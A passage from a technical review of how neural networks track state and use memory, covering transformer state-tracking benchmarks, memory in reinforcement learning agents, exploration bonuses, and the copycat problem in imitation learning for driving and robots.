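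Yang and colleagues also had to guard against a state-based shortcut. In strings that repeat "ab", the automaton is in one machine state after every a and another after every b, so a network can report the right one by looking only at the newest symbol. To make this harder, they inserted a separator after each symbol and asked for the machine state only at the separators. They also removed the usual position information. The network then had to use attention to retrieve even the newest symbol.

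These precautions make the shortcut harder to learn but don't rule it out, because the newest symbol still determines the answer. They show only that the shortcut was available, not that networks prefer it. A cue-conflict test could use a string that breaks the pattern, such as "aab". The automaton would be in a failure state, but the final b would still suggest that the string was valid.

### State tracking in current language models

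*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests state tracking with variables of the kind used in computer programs. Its problems come in four levels of difficulty:

| How a variable changes | Example | Similar task |
|---|---|---|
| It gets one value and keeps it | let x = 4 | none of the three above |
| A new value replaces the old one | x = 4, later x = 2 | the switch |
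| The new value depends on the old one | x = x + 5 | parity |
| It takes its value from another variable | x = y | swapped objects |

The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well when variables kept their values or were directly assigned new ones. On the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. It is unclear from the description of the test whether the models could run code, which would have made the problems easy.

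Distance alone can't explain the difference, because the researchers derived all four versions of each problem from the same original and kept the assignments in the same places. The versions differ in how many of those assignments matter. Changing a variable's value could affect the final answer at a median of 8 percent of steps at the two easier levels, and about 75 percent at the harder levels. These models can retrieve a single relevant event from a long history, but have trouble combining many events in order. Both abilities matter in practice, because a sample of real Python functions included many with very high sensitivity to such changes and many with very low sensitivity.

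The researchers also trained 275-million-weight models from scratch on problems with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them with up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, stayed accurate at every length on all but the hardest level. Transformers eventually failed even when variables never changed, although Yang and colleagues' theory predicts success on such problems. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because transformers with a common type of position information stayed accurate until about ten times the training length, which is as far as Yang and colleagues tested.

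### Repeating the same step

A transformer can also be recurrent if it applies the same layers repeatedly. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to report the final arrangement of five objects after 2 to 10 swaps. A recurrent model applied a single layer once per swap, while an ordinary transformer had seven different layers and used about the same amount of computation. Both were perfect at the training lengths. On 11 to 19 swaps, the recurrent model got the whole arrangement right 90.6 percent of the time and the ordinary transformer 28.1 percent.

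On 20 to 40 swaps, the best recurrent model was right only 35.1 percent of the time, and an ordinary 12-layer transformer was never right. Beyond 40 swaps, every model was close to chance.

The results also depended on the form of the input. In the successful experiments, each swap was a single token and the model received no explicit information about position. When Jung and colleagues added standard position information, the small recurrent model's accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6 to 18 percent. When they also wrote each swap as a short sentence, accuracy fell to 0.3 percent, although it was still perfect at the training lengths. Repeating a layer therefore allows a network to learn a reusable update but doesn't ensure that it will.

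In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, repeat its middle eight layers. They trained it to predict the arrangement after one swap on the first repetition, after two swaps on the second, and so on. They also kept the size of the model's internal activity constant between repetitions. After training on at most 32 swaps, the model tracked all five objects through 512 swaps with 95.5 percent accuracy, averaged over six runs.

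Without the intermediate answers, results were much worse. In a related task, the researchers trained models on up to 16 moves and tested them on 256. Models that received only final answers scored between 15 and 36 percent, where chance was 20 percent, with one exception. That model reached 85 percent by using predictions on shortened versions of each problem as its intermediate targets. Intermediate targets therefore don't always have to come from a person, but this method only works if the beginning of a problem is itself a valid shorter problem.

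### Written-out reasoning and tools

Writing down intermediate results can turn a history-dependent rule into a state-based one. If a model writes the current parity after each bit, its next answer depends only on the last parity it wrote and the next bit. The model then doesn't have to combine the whole history again, which removes the problem that Hahn and Rofin describe. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out intermediate machine states and biased their attention toward recent text. These transformers remained perfectly accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with unusual numbers of ones. The recency bias helped because the information the model needed was close by.

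Writing out the steps does not always let a model handle sequences longer than those it was trained on. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers wrote running totals and still failed at twice the training length. Wang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to write out every arrangement instead of repeating its layers. It was perfectly accurate at the training lengths, but only 0.8 percent accurate on 256 and 512 swaps, which is what guessing among 120 arrangements would give. This may be because the model has to find the next input in an ever longer list, and has learned to do this only for lists of the lengths it was trained on.

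Models with a fixed-size memory, such as Mamba, also have trouble producing long answers. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model eventually fails on any task whose number of likely answers grows without limit. Neither writing out its reasoning nor calling an external tool once prevents this. Repeated calls can, because they let the model store information outside itself and retrieve it when needed. With such an external memory, a Mamba model trained to add numbers of up to five digits could add 1,000-digit numbers. But its training examples showed every step of the procedure, including each use of the memory, so the model didn't have to discover the rule from the answers alone.

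## Do reinforcement learning agents settle for memoryless policies?

Most of the state-tracking experiments supplied the right answer for every training sequence. But a reinforcement learning agent receives only rewards, and its actions determine what it observes. Agents trained this way often learn memoryless policies, even when using memory would bring much more reward. In most of the experiments that traced the cause, the agent lacked the experience that would have made memory useful, or its learning algorithm estimated the value of its actions incorrectly. Very few of the experiments offered a memoryless policy that worked as well as one with memory, so they provide little evidence about whether agents favor memoryless policies when both work equally well.

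Agents can perform much worse without memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The Act of Remembering*, describe a grid in which an invisible force turns nine out of ten upward moves into downward ones. A button switches the force off, and a second press switches it on again. The agent should press the button once and then go to a cookie, but it can't observe whether the force is on. A memoryless policy has to treat each cell the same way before and after the press, so it can't be optimal. Toro Icarte and colleagues also cite a 1994 proof by Singh and colleagues that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that uses history.

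### Why reward can fail to teach memory

To learn to remember a cue, an agent has to encounter it, keep it until it matters, and earn more by acting on it. The usual update, called a policy gradient, connects these steps only loosely:

Δθ ∝ Σₜ Rₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | hₜ).

Here θ denotes the network's weights, Rₜ the total reward from step t onwards, and π(aₜ | hₜ) the probability of the chosen action given the hidden state hₜ. The update makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. It improves how the network stores a cue only if the stored cue already affects the agent's actions.

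Suppose a cue near the start of a maze shows which way to turn at the end, and an agent that wanders at random sees the cue in 10 percent of episodes. If it guesses at the junction, it succeeds half the time. Learning to use the cue would raise its success rate only to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 percent, a small gain that random variation can easily hide. Learning to look for the cue would bring no gain until the agent also used it.

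Long delays add another problem because most algorithms save computation by calculating the gradient over a limited window of steps. If the cue appeared before the window began, the update can't give the network credit for having stored it. In *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018) tested agents on the children's card game Memory, in which players turn over cards to find matching pairs. An LSTM agent and an agent with a large external memory, both trained only on reward, failed to learn the game. The researchers blamed the limited window and the indirectness of the reward signal. Their own agent, MERLIN, found an optimal strategy. It learned what to store by predicting its observations and future rewards, and reward trained only the part that chose actions. MERLIN differed from the other agents in several ways, but its success suggests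 that the difficulty lay in learning what to store.

### Finding the cue

Malegaonkar and colleagues varied exploration and memory separately. They tested five recurrent architectures (GRU, LSTM, RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2) and a memoryless control on three tasks, with ten random starting points for every combination. Within each task, all architectures had the same training settings. Each agent trained either on the task's reward alone or with one of two bonuses for novelty. One of these, called E3B, pays

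b = φ(o)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(o),

where φ(o) is a list of features of the current observation and C summarises the features seen so far in the episode. If the features simply identify the agent's position, this works out as 1/(n + λ), where n is the number of earlier visits to that position and λ is a constant. New places therefore pay the most. The bonus has no access to the agent's hidden state and carries no information about which turn is right.

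In the memory maze described earlier, the agent could see only a 3-by-3 patch of cells, so it had to search for the cue. Without an exploration bonus, the GRU, LSTM and RetNet agents did no better than guessing. Adding the E3B bonus raised the scores of the GRU and RetNet agents by 42 percentage points and the LSTM agent's by 48. The memoryless agent's score rose only from 35 to 50 percent, which is still no better than guessing, so exploration was not enough for an agent that couldn't remember the cue.

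Widening the agents' view to a 7-by-7 patch, which made the cue easy to spot, solved part of the problem. The same three architectures then scored 67 to 76 percent without a bonus and about 96 percent with E3B. GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 had often learned the task even with the narrow view, but their results varied widely between runs.

In another task, the agent had nothing to explore. It saw ten symbols on a fixed schedule and then had to repeat them in reverse order. The GRU and LSTM succeeded about 90 percent of the time, while RetNet and Mamba-2 almost never did. The bonuses made almost no difference, so the failures on this task came from the architectures or their training, not from missing experience.

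### When exploring costs reward

In the remaining task, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode. An agent that remembers its safe steps can therefore find the whole path by trial and error. The table shows success rates in percent under several rewards.

| Architecture | Reward at goal | Same, with E3B | Penalty for leaving the path | Penalty, with E3B | Extra reward for progress |
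|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14 | 18 | 0 | 17 | 31 |
| LSTM | 14 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 26 |
| RetNet | 16 | 56 | 0 | 55 | 75 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 | 63 | 0 | 58 | 67 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 | 34 | 0 | 31 | 44 |
| Memoryless | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Here the bonus helped RetNet and GatedDeltaNet far more than the GRU and LSTM. Remembering a path takes much more memory than remembering one cue, and finding new cells is useless to an agent that can't retain what it learned there. The memoryless agent did worse with the bonus.

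The penalty was 1/128 of the goal reward for each step off the path. An agent that knew the path would never incur it, so the penalty didn't change the best possible result. Yet it reduced every architecture's success rate to zero. The agents learned to avoid falls by moving among cells they knew to be safe until time ran out. Without a bonus, none reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they never received the reward that could have taught them to remember the path. In the runs with a bonus for which the researchers report timing, the first success came within 10,000 steps.

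The other bonus, NovelD, also rescued the agents, although it averaged only 0.3 times the penalty per step. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't have to outweigh the penalty. But the average may be misleading, because NovelD concentrates its rewards on first visits, when a single reward could exceed the penalty for a fall.

More frequent rewards helped only when they were given for progress along the path. Rewarding each step of progress raised RetNet from 16 to 75 percent without any bonus. Small rewards for re-entering familiar cells, designed to be just as frequent, reduced all five architectures with memory to between 2 and 7 percent.

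### Rewards that a simpler machine can reproduce

To explain these differences, Malegaonkar and colleagues define *structural sparsity* using reward machines. A reward is structurally sparse if some machine gives the same expected total reward for every policy but doesn't retain enough history to predict what the agent will observe and earn next. It is also structurally sparse if no finite machine can match the expected reward.

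Their simplest example has a trap on either the left or the right and a goal on the other side. An agent that steps into the trap can try again, and it receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A machine with one state reproduces this reward by giving 1 whenever the agent arrives at the goal. But an agent that went left and fell has the same current observation and machine state as one that went right and fell, even though stepping left next would make the first fall again and take the second to the goal. The agent therefore needs to remember which way it fell, although computing the reward requires no memory of the fall. The cookie domain has the same structure.

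The maze differs because the reward at the junction depends on the cue. In a simplified version, every machine that reproduces the expected reward has to store whether the agent saw the cue and what it was. Looking at the cue and walking past it both earn no immediate reward, so the immediate reward still gives the agent no reason to look. An agent that picks at random among the four opening actions, only one of which reveals the cue, succeeds at best 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 62.5 percent of the time. An agent that always looks can succeed every time. The researchers call this *potential sparsity*, and it explains why a bonus for exploring was so effective in the maze.

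A structurally sparse reward can still train memory, but only indirectly, through the success of whole sequences of actions. Remembering the path leads to more reward, and RetNet learned to remember it in many episodes once the bonus made it explore. The definition of structural sparsity also depends on more than the reward. The full maze meets it merely because several corridor cells look alike, so the researchers had to analyse a simplified version. Their theorem covers only rewards that are sparse in neither sense, so their account of the maze and the hidden path relies on interpreting the experiments.

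### Memory without training

The agents that guessed at the junction had not necessarily forgotten the cue. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read it from the hidden states of agents that had learned without a bonus. The classifier scored 0.93 for the GRU and 0.88 for the LSTM, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the hidden states held information about the cue that the agents didn't act on. The test covered only two runs per architecture, and networks with random, untrained weights scored 0.94 to 1.00, so the test can't show whether training improved the memory.

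In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) kept the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the layers around them. One of their networks, the linear recurrent unit (LRU), updates its hidden state linearly, as state-space models do. Even with fixed recurrent weights, different histories produce different hidden states, and the trained layers learn to use those differences.

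On a task that required recalling one bit after a long run of blank observations, the frozen LRU was perfect at delays of up to 256 steps and the trained LRU at delays of up to 512. The limit was 128 steps for both the frozen and the trained GRU. Across 18 more varied settings, the frozen LRU's average score was 0.464 and the trained LRU's was 0.458, while the frozen GRU reached 89 percent of the trained GRU's score. Training the layers immediately after the recurrent units mattered more, since freezing those as well lowered the LRU's score to 0.392.

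So an agent can have a usable memory before it has learned anything, and the short-memory claim is a weak explanation for failures over delays of this length. But random memory isn't always enough. The researchers cite earlier work in which agents with frozen networks failed at counting tasks.

### Remembering as an action

Toro Icarte and colleagues made memory part of the environment. At every step, their agent chose one action in the world and another that could change an external memory, and its next observation included the memory's contents. A policy that uses only the current observation can then be optimal. In the grid with the invisible force, one bit of memory is enough to record whether the force is on.

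In practice, standard algorithms couldn't reliably learn to use that bit. An agent can write "force off" before pressing the button, which makes its situation look better without changing it. The researchers illustrate the problem with a task in which every observation is identical and the agent earns 1 for taking actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Its memory holds the last action it saved. For an agent that follows the correct sequence, with γ discounting later rewards, the values are:

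- 1 for taking action 3 when the memory holds "2".
- γ for taking action 2 when the memory holds "1".
- γ² for taking action 1 when the memory is empty.

Now suppose the agent starts with action 2 and saves it. It can no longer earn any reward, so the true value of this choice is 0. But the memory holds "2", just as it would after a correct start, so an algorithm that looks one step ahead estimates the value as γ × 1 = γ. With γ = 0.9, it estimates 0.9 for the mistake and 0.81 for the correct start, and therefore abandons a perfect policy. In the experiment, the algorithm kept switching between a perfect policy and one that earned nothing.

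Adding up actual rewards over more steps before relying on an estimate helped, as did replacing the freely writable bits with a buffer in which the agent could save only observations it had made. On a smaller version of the memory maze with a narrow view, agents with a three-observation buffer learned good policies in every run, while about half of the LSTM runs ended in poor ones. On a set of hallway tasks, LSTM agents did no better than random, but agents with a six-observation buffer succeeded.

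Errors in value estimates can also lead to a poor policy, even when memory isn't the obstacle. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. The best policy available to the agent had a cost 10.4 percent higher than an ideal controller with full information. A standard algorithm settled on a policy 35 percent worse than the best available one because its estimates of future costs were biased. Giving the agent a memory of past observations didn't help, but changing how far ahead it looked did.

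### Replacing old information

Some tasks require an agent to discard what it has remembered. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) joined several corridors into one maze. A cue at the start of each corridor showed which way to turn at its end, and each new cue replaced the last. This resembles the switch in the state-tracking experiments, where only the latest setting matters.

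With ten corridors of random length, up to five steps each, LSTM agents completed the maze every time and every other type of agent scored zero. When all corridors were exactly five steps long, Fast and Forgetful Memory, an architecture that stores past inputs as traces that fade at set rates, also had a perfect score. This may be because the relevant cue had always appeared the same number of steps earlier, so the agent could learn a history-dependent shortcut, using that number to find the cue instead of learning to use the latest one.

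The transformer agent's results are harder to interpret because it scored close to 50 percent even with a single corridor, where it had nothing to replace. Its failures in longer mazes therefore aren't specific to overwriting. Every architecture scored zero on a harder task, in which agents had to track coloured cubes that sometimes jumped to new positions.

The LSTM failed in Malegaonkar and colleagues' maze but succeeded in this task, where the agent received each cue without having to search for it and a reward or penalty followed at the next junction. That fits the view that finding the cue was the main obstacle in the maze.

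### Storing history in the world

An agent without internal memory can sometimes use its surroundings instead. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to watch two flashes on a screen, wait for as long as the gap between them, and then look at a target. The gap lasted between 10 and 100 frames. A feedforward agent, which received only the current view, learned to do this fairly well. After the first flash, it moved its gaze along a fixed route, so where it was looking showed how much time had passed. At the second flash, it switched to another route that brought its gaze to the target at about the right moment.

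This policy is memoryless, but the resulting behaviour depends on history, so removing a network's memory doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will be independent of the past. The feedforward agent learned more slowly than an LSTM agent, was less accurate, and generalised less well to new intervals. The LSTM agent kept its gaze almost still and measured time through internal activity that rose between the flashes and fell afterwards. It could also have used its gaze as a clock, so this is weak evidence against a general preference for memoryless policies. An LSTM with frozen random weights learned the task equally well.

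*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of such external memory. If an observation guarantees that an earlier one occurred, as a folded page corner shows that the page was once unfolded, removing the earlier observation from the history loses no predictive information. In the paper's experiments, agents searched a grid for a goal using only the current observation. An agent with 16 weights per action and a visible shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. Agents also needed fewer weights when their own movements left a fading trail, although the reward did not encourage them to leave or follow one.

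These experiments don't show that the trails replaced memory of past events. Each cell had its own faint visual pattern, so the agent could in principle navigate without knowing its history. Random paths and fixed landmarks sometimes helped too, perhaps because they made positions easier to tell apart.

### Preference or difficulty?

Agents often did much better in the mazes and on the hidden path when given bonuses, different rewards or another form of memory, which suggests that their failures came from trouble with exploration and optimisation. Memoryless policies performed badly on these tasks, so the failures are not evidence that agents prefer them. Such evidence has to come from tasks where an agent can succeed with or without memory.

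*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) studied such a task. Four agents each chose an action and tried to predict the others' actions, and all shared a reward for correct predictions. Each agent saw only the previous actions of its two neighbours. When the agents learned together, recurrent and memoryless agents both did almost perfectly, and so did agents that observed nothing. The agents had settled on predictable actions, and the recurrent agents' choices depended little on their observations or hidden states. When the researchers replaced two of the agents with unfamiliar partners, scores fell by about half.

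They then trained new agents alongside partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions from a random starting point. Because this task required memory, recurrent agents learned to use the past to predict their partners, and memoryless agents did worse. Recurrent agents had largely ignored memory when a simpler arrangement worked.

This is some evidence that agents prefer policies that need little memory, which fits the few-states claim. It doesn't support the current-cue claim, because the agents ignored the present as well as the past. The agents also made the task easy by becoming predictable, which wouldn't work if a fixed cue determined the right answer.

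High scores on common benchmarks are equally weak evidence that agents use memory. Tessera and colleagues found that memoryless agents did almost as well as recurrent ones at the card game Hanabi, where players have to infer their own cards from clues. Memoryless agents did better than recurrent ones on simulated robots whose parts had separate controllers, probably because current joint angles and velocities contain most of what a controller needs.

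## When do networks rely on history that they should ignore?

Networks tend to rely on irrelevant history when it predicts the training targets and is easy to use. Many reinforcement learning agents failed to use memory when they needed it, but networks that learn by imitating an expert often do the opposite, repeating the expert's last action and responding too little to the current observation. Old frames also affect the decisions of agents with memory in games where the current frame shows everything that matters. Both findings are evidence against a general bias toward the current observation.

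### A car at a red light

In imitation learning, a network learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains it to predict the expert's action at each moment from the observations so far. Suppose a recording at ten frames per second shows a driver who waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 30 seconds. The driver brakes in the first 300 frames and accelerates in the next 300.

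The intended rule is state-based: brake if the light is red and accelerate if it is green. But "repeat the previous action" also fits the recording almost perfectly. Of the 599 frames that have a predecessor, it is wrong only on the one where the driver sets off. A network that gives the repeated action a probability of 598/599 can predict all these actions at a cost of

598 × 0.0024 + 1 × 9.23 ≈ 10.7 bits,

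while guessing would cost 599 bits. A network that ignored the past and read the light correctly on 98 percent of frames would need about 85 bits. Once a network has learned to copy, reading the light can save at most 11 more bits per recording.

On the road, the copying network waits at the light forever, because its previous action is always "brake". Copying worked in the recording because the driver was watching the light, so the driver's previous action carried information about it, but on the road the previous action is the network's own. Testing the network on more recordings of the driver wouldn't reveal the problem, because the previous action in those is also the driver's.

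### From causal confusion to the copycat problem

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the general failure, in which a network bases its actions on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. One example is a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on, so hiding the dashboard makes it drive better.

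In one experiment, de Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous action on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, networks that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions in new recordings better than networks that didn't, but scored worse when playing the game. They also reproduce results from a driving simulation, where a network that received the car's recent path predicted expert driving better than one that didn't, but covered only about half the distance.

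The dashboard light and the printed action are part of the current image. If the state is the current observation, a rule that uses them is state-based, even though they carry information from the past. Other cases require earlier frames. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained networks to control simulated robots from two successive frames that showed joint positions but not speeds. They named the tendency to repeat earlier actions the copycat problem, and expected it whenever an expert's successive actions are similar and the network can infer past actions from its observations.

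To measure copying, a small separate network was trained to predict each action from the previous nine. Its error was about 3 to 38 times lower on the imitating networks' actions than on the experts'. The imitators' behaviour was therefore much more repetitive, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move.

Wen and colleagues' remedy trains a second network to predict the previous action from the first network's internal features, and trains the first network to make that prediction harder. The second network also receives the current action, so the features only have to lose information about the previous action that the current one doesn't already provide. The remedy more than doubled the reward of a simulated walking robot, from 592 to 1,296, although the expert's reward was 2,428.

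In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) found that what they call the inertia problem, in which a car stops and never moves again, became more common with more training data. Under the description-length account, however, more data should eventually make copying less attractive, since every recorded change of action counts against the copying rule. The problem may persist because the light alone doesn't predict exactly when a driver will set off, so the previous action remains useful however many recordings the network receives.

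The driving system in *TransFuser* (2022) handles the inertia problem with a hand-written rule. If the car hasn't moved for 55 seconds, which is longer than a red light should last, it creeps forward for 1.5 seconds unless its laser scanner detects something just ahead.

### How much do driving networks copy?

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, tested driving networks in a simulator. They withheld the car's speed, so a network could judge motion only by comparing frames. Adding six past frames raised the average number of successful trips in dense traffic from 13 to 34. But in many of the remaining failures, the car stopped for an obstacle and never restarted.

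They then ran what amounts to a cue-conflict test. They took moments when the car was moving and the network chose to keep going, and replaced every past frame with a copy of the current one. The road ahead was unchanged, but the car now appeared to be stationary. In 41 percent of cases, the altered history overrode the current frame and the network switched to stopping, although the researchers say nothing in these scenes required it to stop.

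Their remedy trains one part of the network to predict only how the action will change, a task where copying the previous action doesn't help. A second part combines the resulting features with the current frame to choose an action. Switches to stopping fell to 16 percent, and successful trips in dense traffic rose to 52. Giving more weight to training frames where the action changes raised successful trips only to 42, and randomly hiding past frames barely helped.

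A later benchmark keeps the history the same and changes the destination. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) gave a planner one second of recorded driving and then assigned an extended set of goals that required, for example, a turn where the original driver had gone straight. The planner reached 51 percent of the original goals but only 21 percent of those in the extended set. This drop doesn't measure copying alone, because the planner's inputs, as the paper describes them, don't include the goal. When the researchers always chose the one of its six proposed paths that ended nearest the goal, it reached 31 percent. Adding reinforcement learning, with the goal as an input, raised this to 50 percent, but the car also collided and left the road more often.

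Recent driving models still depend heavily on past motion. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examines a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. In scenes such as work zones and dense pedestrian traffic, removing the record of the car's own motion changed the planned speed about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras. Vision's relative influence was much greater on steering than on speed. Some dependence on past motion is appropriate, since a car's speed over the next few seconds depends on its speed now. *Not All History Helps* (2026) notes that past motion is useful while a car moves steadily but can mislead when it brakes, stops or restarts. The paper's planner therefore suppresses history that it estimates to be unreliable.

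### Do robots copy too?

Most large robot models use only the current frame or a few recent ones, partly because longer histories have often made them worse. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four real tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers without opening the same one twice. Robots succeeded 14.4 percent of the time when they used only the current frame and 12.8 percent when they also received a long series of past frames.

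In one task, a robot had to put two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. Robots given a long history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Mark and colleagues attribute this to the small range of histories in the training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and histories from skilled demonstrators rarely contain mistakes.

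The researchers also tried teaching the network what to remember. In a simulated task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit password, so it needed to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers trained part of the network to output this number as well. Its outputs became more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent, and the robot's success rate fell from 56 to 19 percent. The network had learned to infer the number of presses from details that were reliable only in expert histories.

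Their remedy keeps the current frame and a few past frames in which something important happened, such as a successful grasp. A separate vision-language model selects these frames. In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) use such a model only during training, to teach a smaller network to summarise the history. On their tasks, a policy that received every past frame never succeeded.

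The table compares results from three of these studies. Each remedy is the researchers' own.

| Task | Current frame only | With past frames | Past frames and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trips in dense traffic (Chuang and colleagues) | 13 | 34 | 52 |
| Reward of a simulated walker (Wen and colleagues) | 363 | 592 | 1,296 |
| Reward of a simulated humanoid (Wen and colleagues) | 587 | 565 | 671 |
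| Success on four robot tasks (Mark and colleagues) | 14% | 13% | 54% |

Adding past frames made little difference in two rows and helped in the others, but every remedy for copying produced larger gains from them. Copying can therefore be a serious problem even when history helps overall.

Some networks may rely on past actions too little. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of robot policy by how well the previous action predicted the next one. Policies trained to output a single best action were more predictable than the expert, as in the copycat problem. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert. Some of this may be random variation between samples rather than neglect of the past. But when the researchers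 trained diffusion policies to also reproduce past actions, predictability rose to about the expert's level and the average success rate roughly tripled. This is the opposite of the approach taken by Wen and colleagues, who improved their networks by removing information about past actions.

The damage from long histories also depends on the amount of data and the architecture. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies and found that the disadvantage of long histories shrank as they added demonstrations. One common transformer design often failed with long histories, while another network design usually did well. In a task of pushing a block to the centre and then back to its starting side, policies trained with long histories and little data often failed at the pushing itself. Those that completed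 it usually chose the correct side, so they had remembered where the block started. Training one policy on histories of several lengths made up for much of the shortage of data.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, note that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix or expensive online help from an expert. They also cite researchers who attribute the failures to feedback instead: small errors lead a network into situations missing from the demonstrations, where it makes further errors. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the red-light example, because copying past actions does no harm until the network's own actions become its history.

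### Old frames in fully visible games

The robots in these tests needed some of their history, but Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, studied agents that needed none. They built ten simple video games, each with a version that shows everything the player needs and a version that hides part of it. In the second version of Breakout, for example, the ball disappears. Both versions of each game have the same rules, actions and image format.

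The researchers trained agents with seven kinds of memory. If J is the average total reward, their first two measures are

observability gap = J(memory, full view) − J(memory, partial view)

memory bias = J(memory, full view) − J(no memory, full view).

The observability gap is the reward an agent loses because it has to reconstruct hidden information from the past. The memory bias is the effect of adding memory to an agent that doesn't need it. Rearranging the definitions gives

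J(memory, partial view) = J(no memory, full view) + memory bias − observability gap.

Two architectures can therefore earn nearly the same reward for different reasons. With a partial view, Gated DeltaNet scored 0.469 and a simplified GRU scored 0.471. Gated DeltaNet's observability gap was 0.090 smaller, so it recovered hidden information better, but its memory bias was 0.091 lower, which cancelled the advantage.

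The memory bias was negative for all seven architectures, so adding memory reduced reward when the current frame was enough. In the two games where the researchers varied memory size, adding layers tended to worsen the bias, while enlarging the hidden state tended to narrow the observability gap.

A third measure, recall density, shows which frames influence an agent's estimates of future reward. For each frame in an episode, the researchers calculate how much a small change to its pixels would change the estimates at the end. They then divide by the total for all frames:

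recall density of frame t = gₜ / (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₙ),

where gₜ is the combined size of the gradients for frame t. If three frames have gradients of 1, 1 and 2, their recall densities are 25, 25 and 50 percent. Averaging over many episodes shows how much influence the beginning, middle and end usually have.

In the fully visible games, future reward depends only on the current frame and what the agent does next, so an ideal agent would have a recall density of 100 percent for the current frame. But in every game and with every architecture, frames from the first two-thirds of an episode had substantial influence. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing. It occurred even though a connection carried the current frame around the memory, so the agents could have ignored the past.

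Recall density measures sensitivity to small changes, not how often old frames lead to a wrong decision. An old frame can also repeat information in the current one, in which case using it does no harm in normal play. The researchers suggest that value smearing may help explain the negative memory bias, but they have not shown that it causes the bias.

### One odd frame can disturb later decisions

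When Wang and colleagues added noise to a single past frame in recorded episodes, the agents' later estimates changed, and sometimes their preferred action did too. The experiment tested whether spreading influence over many frames could make an agent more robust, because each frame would matter less. In a recurrent network, the effect of the noisy frame can remain in the hidden state long after the frame has gone, which the researchers call recurrent state contamination.

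The noise might have disrupted the part of the network that processes images instead of the memory, so the researchers also shuffled the first few frames of an episode without altering the images. Every frame was familiar and only the order was unusual, but later decisions still changed. The same happened with a transformer in a pole-balancing game, so the problem isn't limited to recurrent networks. The experiments covered agents trained from scratch on images and did not include large language models or agents that learn to predict their environment.

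### A useful cue from any time

The copycat problem and shortcuts based on the present both arise because a network tends to use whatever cue predicts the target and is easy to extract, whether that cue is in the present or the past. In the treasure task, the easy cue is the lamp, which is part of the current observation. At the red light, it is the car's previous action, which a network can infer by comparing two frames. The traffic light is in the current frame, but it may be small, and the network has to learn which light applies to its lane.

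The red light is therefore a counterexample to the current-cue claim, and also to the few-states claim when the car's speed isn't part of the observation. Copying then requires two memory states, "brake" and "accelerate", while obeying the light requires only one, so a bias toward few memory states would favor obeying the light.

Value smearing fits this explanation less well, because the current frame in those games is both predictive and easy to access. A likelier explanation is that training does little to make agents ignore the past. Even a recurrent network with random weights mixes old frames into its hidden state, and gradient descent reduces their influence only where that lowers the loss. While the agent plays in its usual way, old frames may rarely cause errors large enough for training to correct.

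## Can reward machines recover a history-dependent reward from data?

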